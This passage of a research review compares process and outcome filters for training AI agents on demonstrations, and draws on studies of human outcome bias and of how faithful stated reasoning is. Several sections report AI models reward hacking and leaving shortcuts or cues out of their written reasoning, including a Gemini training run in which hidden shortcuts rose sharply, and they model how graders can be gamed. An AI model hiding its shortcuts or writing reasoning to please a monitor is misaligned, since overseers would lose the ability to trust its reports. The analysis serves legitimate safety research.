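Wu and colleagues report that requiring a good process score filters out 21.2% of "lucky passes", but they don't say what total this percentage refers to. *AgentLens* (Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) gives a clearer count for coding agents, based on 1,136 passing runs by eight AI models on problems from SWE-bench Verified. A program compared each run with other passing runs on the same problem and checked whether the agent explored, edited and tested in a sensible order. It classed 122 runs (10.7%) as lucky.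 The share ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 23.2% for GPT-4.1.

In 42 of the lucky runs, the agent reached a correct patch through repeated, poorly planned attempts. In 41, it made a partial fix that passed because the tests didn't check the missing part. Another 19 runs were short and included no checking, and five were long and unfocused. The other 15 solved the problem in a valid but unusual way, so they may not count as lucky. Without them, the share of lucky runs falls to 9.4%. The share also depends on the cut-off, which Sahoo and colleagues based on the score that best separated passing runs from failing ones in a pilot study. They did not train a model on the runs.

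### Random successes against the best-graded ones

For their training experiment, Wu and colleagues collected 20,415 runs by Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 on tasks from three other benchmarks. About 7,200 of the runs succeeded and had a process score of at least 0.65. They fine-tuned Qwen3 models of three sizes on the 5,000 of these with the highest process scores, and separately on 5,000 successful runs chosen at random.

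They then gave each model three attempts at 229 ClawTrack tasks. Each attempt received a process score and a task score, which measures the result. An attempt passed if its task score was at least 0.75 and its process score at least 0.60.

| Model size (parameters) | Training runs | Passed at least once | Passed all three times | Task score | Process score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 billion | None | 26 | 6 | 0.285 | 0.202 |
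| 14 billion | Random successes | 34 | 8 | 0.326 | 0.247 |
| 14 billion | Best-graded successes | 44 | 12 | 0.410 | 0.372 |
| 30 billion | None | 44 | 13 | 0.439 | 0.311 |
| 30 billion | Random successes | 57 | 16 | 0.479 | 0.363 |
| 30 billion | Best-graded successes | 73 | 21 | 0.569 | 0.517 |
| 80 billion | None | 52 | 17 | 0.505 | 0.348 |
| 80 billion | Random successes | 67 | 22 | 0.551 | 0.407 |
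| 80 billion | Best-graded successes | 86 | 30 | 0.637 | 0.569 |

The pass figures are almost certainly numbers of tasks, not percentages. They are all whole numbers, while the benchmark's main results are percentages with a decimal place. If the largest Qwen model's 86 were a percentage, the model would beat the benchmark's leader, Claude Opus 4.7 (76.4%), despite a much lower task score (0.637 against 0.847). As a count, 86 out of 229 tasks is 37.6%, close to the 37.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which has a similar task score (0.640).

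Choosing runs by process score therefore raised the number of tasks passed at least once by 10, 16 and 19, or 4.4, 7.0 and 8.3 percentage points.

### A partly circular test

An evaluation is circular if it rewards the same quality that the filter selected for. This experiment used the same kind of process grader to choose the training data and to help decide which attempts passed. Suppose a model gets a good result in 40% of attempts both before and after training. If the grader approves of the conduct in half of the attempts with good results before training and three-quarters of them afterwards, the pass rate rises from 20% to 30%, even though good results are no more common.

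The task score is better evidence because it doesn't use the process grader. All three models scored 0.08 to 0.09 higher when trained on the best-graded runs than when trained on random successes. This gain was about twice what training on random successes had added to the original models. A fifth of the task score measures how well the agent recovered from errors in its tools, which partly reflects conduct. But to explain the smallest model's whole gain, the recovery part would have had to rise by 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1, which seems unlikely.

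Reporting how many attempts reached a task score of 0.75, whatever their process score, would remove the circularity from the pass figures.

The filter may also have changed the mix of training data. One of the three sources, WildClawBench, also supplied some of the test tasks, so if its runs tended to get higher process scores, the filtered set gave the models more practice on tasks similar to those in the test. The filter could also have favoured one of the three demonstrators. Wu and colleagues do not break down the two training sets by source or demonstrator. Training on a random sample with the same mix as the filtered set would show how much this mattered.

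Both training sets contained only successful runs, so the experiment compares an outcome filter with outcome and process filters combined. It does not show how a process filter would perform alone. The researchers also did not test whether training on either set led to reward hacking, or whether the filter works on human demonstrations.

### Each filter alone and both together

Gao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo*, tested the two filters separately. Each agent received a small language model and a benchmark, and tried to raise the model's score by choosing training data and running the training.

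The process filter dropped runs with bad habits, such as repeatedly changing the training method without examining what had gone wrong. The outcome filter dropped runs that did not measurably improve the small model. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters on the runs that passed each filter, and on those that passed both. They tested each version on 12 combinations of small model and benchmark. A score of 0 means the small model did not improve, and 100 means it matched its developer's fine-tuned version.

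| Training runs | Average score | Combinations with at least one completed training run | Combinations improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome filter | 26.1 | 10 of 12 | 8 of 12 |
| Process filter | 30.7 | 12 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| Both filters | 53.3 | 12 of 12 | 9 of 12 |

Before fine-tuning, the Qwen model averaged 5.8. These scores depend on how well the small models perform on the benchmarks, so they are not circular in the way ClawTrack's are.

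The difference between the two single filters is too small to be conclusive with only 12 combinations. The combined filter leads by much more, but more than half of its advantage over the process filter came from one benchmark, which tests whether a model can call software functions correctly. Gao and colleagues do not report the sizes of the two single-filter sets. They removed runs detected as cheating, but do not say whether the outcome-only set still contained them.

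The agent trained with both filters failed to improve any small model on AIME 2025, a difficult maths contest. Gao and colleagues attribute this to the outcome filter, which removed most runs on hard maths because those runs rarely produced an improvement. But the agent trained with only the process filter also scored 0 on AIME, even though that filter did not require an improvement. Keeping well-conducted failures may not help if none of them contains a method that works.

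### Choosing among successful runs

Several other studies tested their models on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks that an agent completes by typing commands into a computer. The benchmark's tests check only the result, so a process filter can't raise the score just by teaching a model to take steps that a grader rates highly.

In *Meta-Task*, Pan, He and colleagues (2026) started with 5,004 runs that had passed their tests. An AI judge reduced these to 3,221, mainly by rejecting very short runs and those in which the agent took a shortcut because the files revealed too much of the solution. Like ClawTrack, this experiment added a process filter to an outcome filter. Qwen3-32B scored 28.5% when trained on all the passing runs and 31.8% when trained on the smaller set. The gain was about three tasks, averaged over three test runs.

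Yang, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?*, measured conduct more simply, by the share of an agent's actions that came after it had looked at the relevant file or folder. Running a script counts if the agent has read that script first, but not if it has only read an unrelated file. They collected several successful runs by DeepSeek-V3.2 on the same tasks and made three training sets of about 1,100 runs each. Qwen3-32B scored 14.6% when trained on the runs with the highest shares, 13.8% on a random selection and 11.8% on the runs with the lowest. Such a filter may therefore help more by removing careless runs than by finding the most careful ones.

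Changing how the demonstrator worked had a larger effect. When Yang and colleagues told Claude Opus 4.6 to inspect the files thoroughly before changing anything, the model trained on its runs scored 19.5%, up from 15.4%. Claude's own success rate on the training tasks rose from 88.7% to 95.4%. Better instructions can improve the demonstrations without discarding any data.

### Keeping the failures

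*CLI-Universe* (2026), *Terminal-Universe* (2026), *Terminal-World* (2026) and *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) compare training on only successful runs with training on both successful and failed runs, and their results conflict.

| Study | With failures | Successes only | Number of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| *CLI-Universe* | 28.2% | 33.4% | 10,000 against 6,000 |
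| *Terminal-Universe*, easier tasks | 56.0% | 56.4% | 35,100 against 25,400 |
| *Terminal-Universe*, harder tasks | 53.2% | 55.4% | 7,100 against 3,500 |
| *Terminal-World*, smaller model | 12.4% | 10.1% | 2,300 in each set |
| *Terminal-World*, larger model | 18.0% | 15.7% | 2,300 in each set |
| *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* | 12.4% | 5.1% | Over half removed, leaving 83,400 |

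The last row shows the largest difference, but the filter also removed more than half of the data. *Terminal-World* controls for this by using sets of equal size, and it suggests that failures help because they cover harder tasks and show the agent correcting its errors. However, each of its differences is only two tasks out of 89. In a further test, training the model to avoid the failed runs worked even worse than leaving them out, probably because those runs contain many correct steps.

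*A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026) tested a related method, in which a stronger model takes over a task from the model being trained. The effects were also mixed, and the results did not establish that discarding the stronger model's failures helps.

None of these comparisons sorted the failures by conduct. Yang and colleagues came closer by training models on 2,500 failed runs by DeepSeek-V3.2, which usually looked around more than the other demonstrators before acting. Qwen3-32B scored 16.1% after training on these failures, slightly more than the 15.4% it reached with 8,100 successful runs by Claude Opus 4.6, which rarely looked around first. It scored higher still, 20.6%, with DeepSeek's successful runs, but there were also 8,100 of those, compared with 2,500 failures. The smaller Qwen3-8B learned little from the failures, scoring 3.5%, compared with 5.6% for Claude's successes.

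In *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence*, Zou, Ma and colleagues (2026) filtered about 3,070 runs and kept 2,852. The demonstrator succeeded on only half of a sample of 100 tasks, so the filter evidently did not require success, and about half of the kept runs were probably failures. Fine-tuning on all 2,852 runs raised the score of Qwen3.5-27B on Terminal-Bench 2.0 from 41.6% to 55.8%. They did not train a model on the successes alone, so the failures may have contributed to this gain or reduced it.

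## How far a judgement of someone's reasoning can be trusted

A process filter needs a person or an AI model to judge how well a demonstrator acted or reasoned. Even a competent judge can be misled by knowing how the attempt ended, or by stated reasons that don't match what the demonstrator was thinking. Psychologists have studied both problems in people since the 1970s. A third problem arises when demonstrators, human or AI, learn what the judge likes to read.

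### The same operation with two endings

Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, asked 20 undergraduates to rate medical decisions. In one case, a painful heart condition has forced a 55-year-old man to stop working. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician decides to operate. The students rated the decision from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct), and were reminded in the instructions to judge the thinking behind it.

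Each student rated the case twice, with other cases in between. In one version the operation succeeded, and in the other the man died. The students also rated versions in which the patient made the decision, and similar cases about liver surgery.

| Decision | Average rating after success | Average rating after failure |
|---|---|---|
| Heart surgery, physician decides | 0.85 | −0.05 |
| Heart surgery, patient decides | 1.00 | 0.75 |
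| Liver surgery, physician decides | 0.45 | −0.30 |
| Liver surgery, patient decides | 1.05 | 0.35 |

A rating of 0 meant that the opposite decision would have been equally good. A filter that kept every decision with an average rating above 0 would therefore have kept both physicians' decisions when the operation worked and dropped them when it failed.

Over all seven pairs of cases, success raised the rating by an average of 0.70 points, an effect called outcome bias. Baron and Hershey afterwards asked eight of the students whether the outcome should count. Seven said it should not, but their ratings had still shown the bias. Four of the eight said they had ignored the outcome, yet they had rated successes 0.29 to 1.43 points higher than failures.

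A reader might suspect that a real physician knew more than the description revealed, so Baron and Hershey also used gambles with known odds. A man could take $200 or an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, students rated his decision to gamble 7.5 on average if he won and −6.5 if he lost. When he took the $200 instead, the average rating was 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won.

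Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart surgery case with 692 people online. Each person saw only one ending, so nobody could remember an earlier rating and repeat it, as many of the original students had done. Ratings were 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations higher after a success than after a failure, compared with 0.21 to 0.53 in the original experiment. With a gap of that size, a random person who read about a success would give a higher rating than one who read about a failure roughly 70–80% of the time. Among people who said the outcome should not count, the gap was still 0.64 standard deviations, although that estimate is less precise.

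### What the ending does to a process filter

A process filter is meant to keep sound attempts that failed and reject unsound ones that worked, whereas an outcome filter does the opposite. Outcome bias pushes a reviewer towards the wrong decision in both cases.

In the warehouse example, a reviewer who didn't know how the orders turned out approved 95% of the careful recordings and 10% of the careless ones. Suppose a second reviewer sees the endings and approves 98% of the careful recordings that end with the right item and 60% of those that end with the wrong one. For careless recordings, the second reviewer's approval rates are 25% with the right item and 2% with the wrong one.

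| Recording | Number | Kept with the ending hidden | Kept with the ending shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks the label, right item | 540 | 513 | 529 |
| Checks the label, wrong item | 60 | 57 | 36 |
| Skips the check, right item | 300 | 30 | 75 |
| Skips the check, wrong item | 100 | 10 | 2 |

Of the recordings the reviewer keeps, 7% are careless when the endings are hidden and 12% are careless when they are shown. If this bias grew until the reviewer approved every recording with a good ending and rejected every recording with a bad one, the process filter would keep the same recordings as an outcome filter, but it would still require paying someone to watch 1,000 recordings.

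An outcome can sometimes help in judging the quality of a decision. Baron and Hershey point out that a judge who can't see what the decision-maker knew may reasonably treat the result as a clue to it. This applies to many demonstrations, because recordings often leave out what the demonstrator noticed. But a developer who wants to use that clue can hide the endings from reviewers and apply a separate outcome filter, which lets the developer control how much the result counts. When reviewers know the ending, it affects every rating by an unknown amount.

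Hiding the outcome from a reviewer can be difficult. A reviewer of driving clips can stop watching before the situation resolves, though Tesla's labellers may not have done so. In a coding run, however, test results appear throughout the record, and a reviewer who can solve a maths problem will know whether the answer is right. Length can also reveal the outcome, as it did when failed robot recordings ran to the time limit. Agreement among reviewers or AI graders does little to show that their judgements are sound, because the outcome may influence them all in the same way.

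AI graders may be less prone to this bias than people. In an experiment by Ling and colleagues, knowing the right answers hardly affected how well models spotted faulty steps. But the researchers did not test for outcome bias, which would require giving the models the same reasoning with a good ending and with a bad one.

### Reasons that people give afterwards

A developer could ask demonstrators to explain their actions, so that reviewers have more to judge than visible conduct, but those explanations may be inaccurate. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) reviews evidence that people may have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their choices. People sometimes don't notice what influenced them, or notice it but don't realise it had any effect.

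In one experiment, shoppers compared four pairs of stockings laid in a row and picked the best. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the researchers asked whether it had mattered, nearly everyone said no.

Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people asked to explain a choice usually give a cause that seems plausible to them. Such an explanation can be correct, but only because the real cause happens to be plausible. They also found that people who only read about an experiment tended to guess the same reasons the participants gave. If that applies to driving, asking drivers afterwards why they braked may not produce much better reasons than asking labellers who weren't in the car.

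AI models also leave things that influenced their answers out of their written reasoning. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 and other reasoning models more faithful?*, added cues to multiple-choice questions, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favoured one answer. The reasoning model DeepSeek R1 acknowledged the cue in 59% of the cases where it changed the model's answer, compared with 7% for an ordinary DeepSeek model. Written reasoning is therefore more informative from some models than from others, but even R1 often left the cue out.

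### Thinking aloud

The psychologists K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon replied that the reliability of a report depends on when and how a researcher asks for it. In their view, people can accurately report what they are attending to at that moment. If asked later, they have to rely on memory, and if asked about causes, they may have to guess because they never attended to them. Ericsson and Simon argued that saying thoughts aloud mostly just slows people down, whereas having to explain each step can change how they think.

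Both sides could be right about the stockings. A shopper who thought aloud would probably have talked about the fabric and the stitching. That would have accurately recorded what the shopper was paying attention to, but left out the real cause of the choice, which was the stockings' position.

For someone collecting demonstrations, this favours having people think aloud during the task over asking for their reasons at the end, and asking what they are thinking over asking why. This is practical for a maths problem or office work. It is less practical for driving, where talking could distract the driver, and for skills that have become automatic, because an expert may have few conscious steps to report.

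A form that demands a reason for every action would push experts who can't explain their actions to invent reasons. If the filter then favoured complete explanations, it would keep more demonstrations from the people who invent them most fluently.

Reviewers can also treat what demonstrators say differently from what they leave out. If a demonstrator says "I'm just guessing here", reviewers have a good reason to drop that step, but a demonstrator who doesn't mention guessing may still have guessed.

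### A penalty that reached the reasoning

A record of reasoning can stop being informative once a developer trains on it. Google described an example when it released its model Gemini 4 Argon. In a small training run that was not part of any released model, a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) introduces the company's safety work, and the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (Google, 2026) contains the figures.

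According to a report quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent during training, while signs of reward hacking in the solutions themselves rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

The table applies these figures to 1,000 attempts, assuming that 100 of them took a shortcut at the start and that the 26% rise applies to shortcuts in general. The last row assumes that a process filter drops every attempt whose reasoning mentions a shortcut, and that honest attempts never mention one.

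| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that take a shortcut | 100 | 126 |
| Shortcuts the model mentions | 89 | 80 |
| Shortcuts it doesn't mention | 11 | 46 |
| Shortcuts as a share of attempts that pass the filter | 1.2% | 5.0% |

Anyone who monitored only the vocabulary would have concluded that cheating had fallen by more than half. The filter would still have been useful at the end, but would have let through four times as many shortcuts.

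In a comparable run where the penalty was computed without access to the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts at about the same rate throughout. This suggests the penalty caused the fall in mentions, but not necessarily the rise in shortcuts.

The filter in the table also has a side effect when a developer uses it only once. At the start of training, it would have removed 89 of the 100 shortcuts and kept only the 11 that the model didn't mention. A second model trained on the kept attempts would see far fewer shortcuts, but it would also see no examples of admitting to one.

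### Filtering once and training repeatedly

A process filter that a researcher designs years after people played chess on Lichess may misjudge some of their games, but the players could not have chosen their moves to exploit its mistakes. Training a model repeatedly against a grader does teach the model to exploit the grader's mistakes, because training makes whatever the grader approves more common, including what it approves wrongly.

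Suppose that of 1,000 reasoning traces, 600 are sound, 396 are obviously unsound and four are unsound but read well. A grader approves only 80% of the sound traces, because honest reasoning often includes hesitation and dead ends. It approves 10% of the obviously unsound traces and 95% of the four unsound ones that read well. The developer trains a model to copy the approved traces exactly, has it write new ones and filters those too.

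| Rounds | Sound | Unsound but reads well |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 0.4% |
| 1 | 92% | 0.7% |
| 10 | 96% | 3.6% |
| 30 | 46% | 54% |

One round greatly improves the traces, but after 30 rounds there are fewer sound ones than at the start. The grader's accuracy on each kind of trace stays the same throughout. By the end it approves nearly every trace, so the approval rate doesn't reveal the decline.

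This calculation understates what reinforcement learning could do, since a model that makes its own attempts may find persuasive kinds of bad reasoning that weren't in the original traces. Google's comparison suggests that hiding the reasoning from the grader helps, but it may not be enough. In *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, Baum (2026) argues from an analysis of incentives that training on rewards can favour reasoning biased towards a convenient conclusion, even when the reward doesn't directly evaluate the reasoning.

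Even when a developer downloads a set of traces and filters it only once, the traces may come from an AI model that has already been trained for many rounds against a similar grader.

### Demonstrators who know how they are graded

People can adapt to a grader too. Suppose a company pays people to write out their reasoning on maths problems, but only for solutions that a reviewer approves. The writers soon learn that reviewers reject hesitation and dead ends, so some solve the problem on scrap paper and then write a tidy account of how they might have solved it. The company still receives human demonstrations, but some of them were written to pass its filter and don't record how the writer reached the answer.

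A fixed record differs from repeated training in whether the grade on one demonstration can affect the next. This applies to both human and machine demonstrators. Writers who are told the criteria in advance can adapt once, by guessing what will please the reviewer, while those who get a grade after every solution can keep improving their guesses.

A company can create the same effect through its choice of whose contracts to renew, even if no writer changes. Suppose 10 of 200 writers tidy up their reasoning and get 95% of their solutions approved, while the other 190 record it honestly and get 80% approved. After 100 solutions each, the company renews only the contracts of the 20 writers with the highest approval rates. Those 20 will include nearly all of the writers who tidy up their reasoning, so that group's share of the workforce rises from 5% to about half.

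Ranking StarCraft players over many games was a good way to reduce the effect of luck. Ranking writers over many grades also reduces the effect of luck, but it increases the effect of any consistent preference the grader has. If the grader prefers tidy writing, the ranking will very reliably identify the tidiest writers.

Instructions are less risky when a developer can observe the conduct directly. If a company requires drivers to come to a full stop, a driver who stops only because of the rule has still demonstrated a full stop, and the car's speed record can confirm it. But a writer who is required to describe careful reasoning may do so without having reasoned carefully.

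A company that wants honest reasoning could pay for every completed session, approved or not, record people's thoughts as they work, and withhold grades until collection ends. It could also set aside some demonstrations collected before anyone knew the grading criteria, to compare with later ones. If the later demonstrations get much higher grades but models trained on them do no better on new problems than models trained on the early ones, the writers have probably learned to please the grader.
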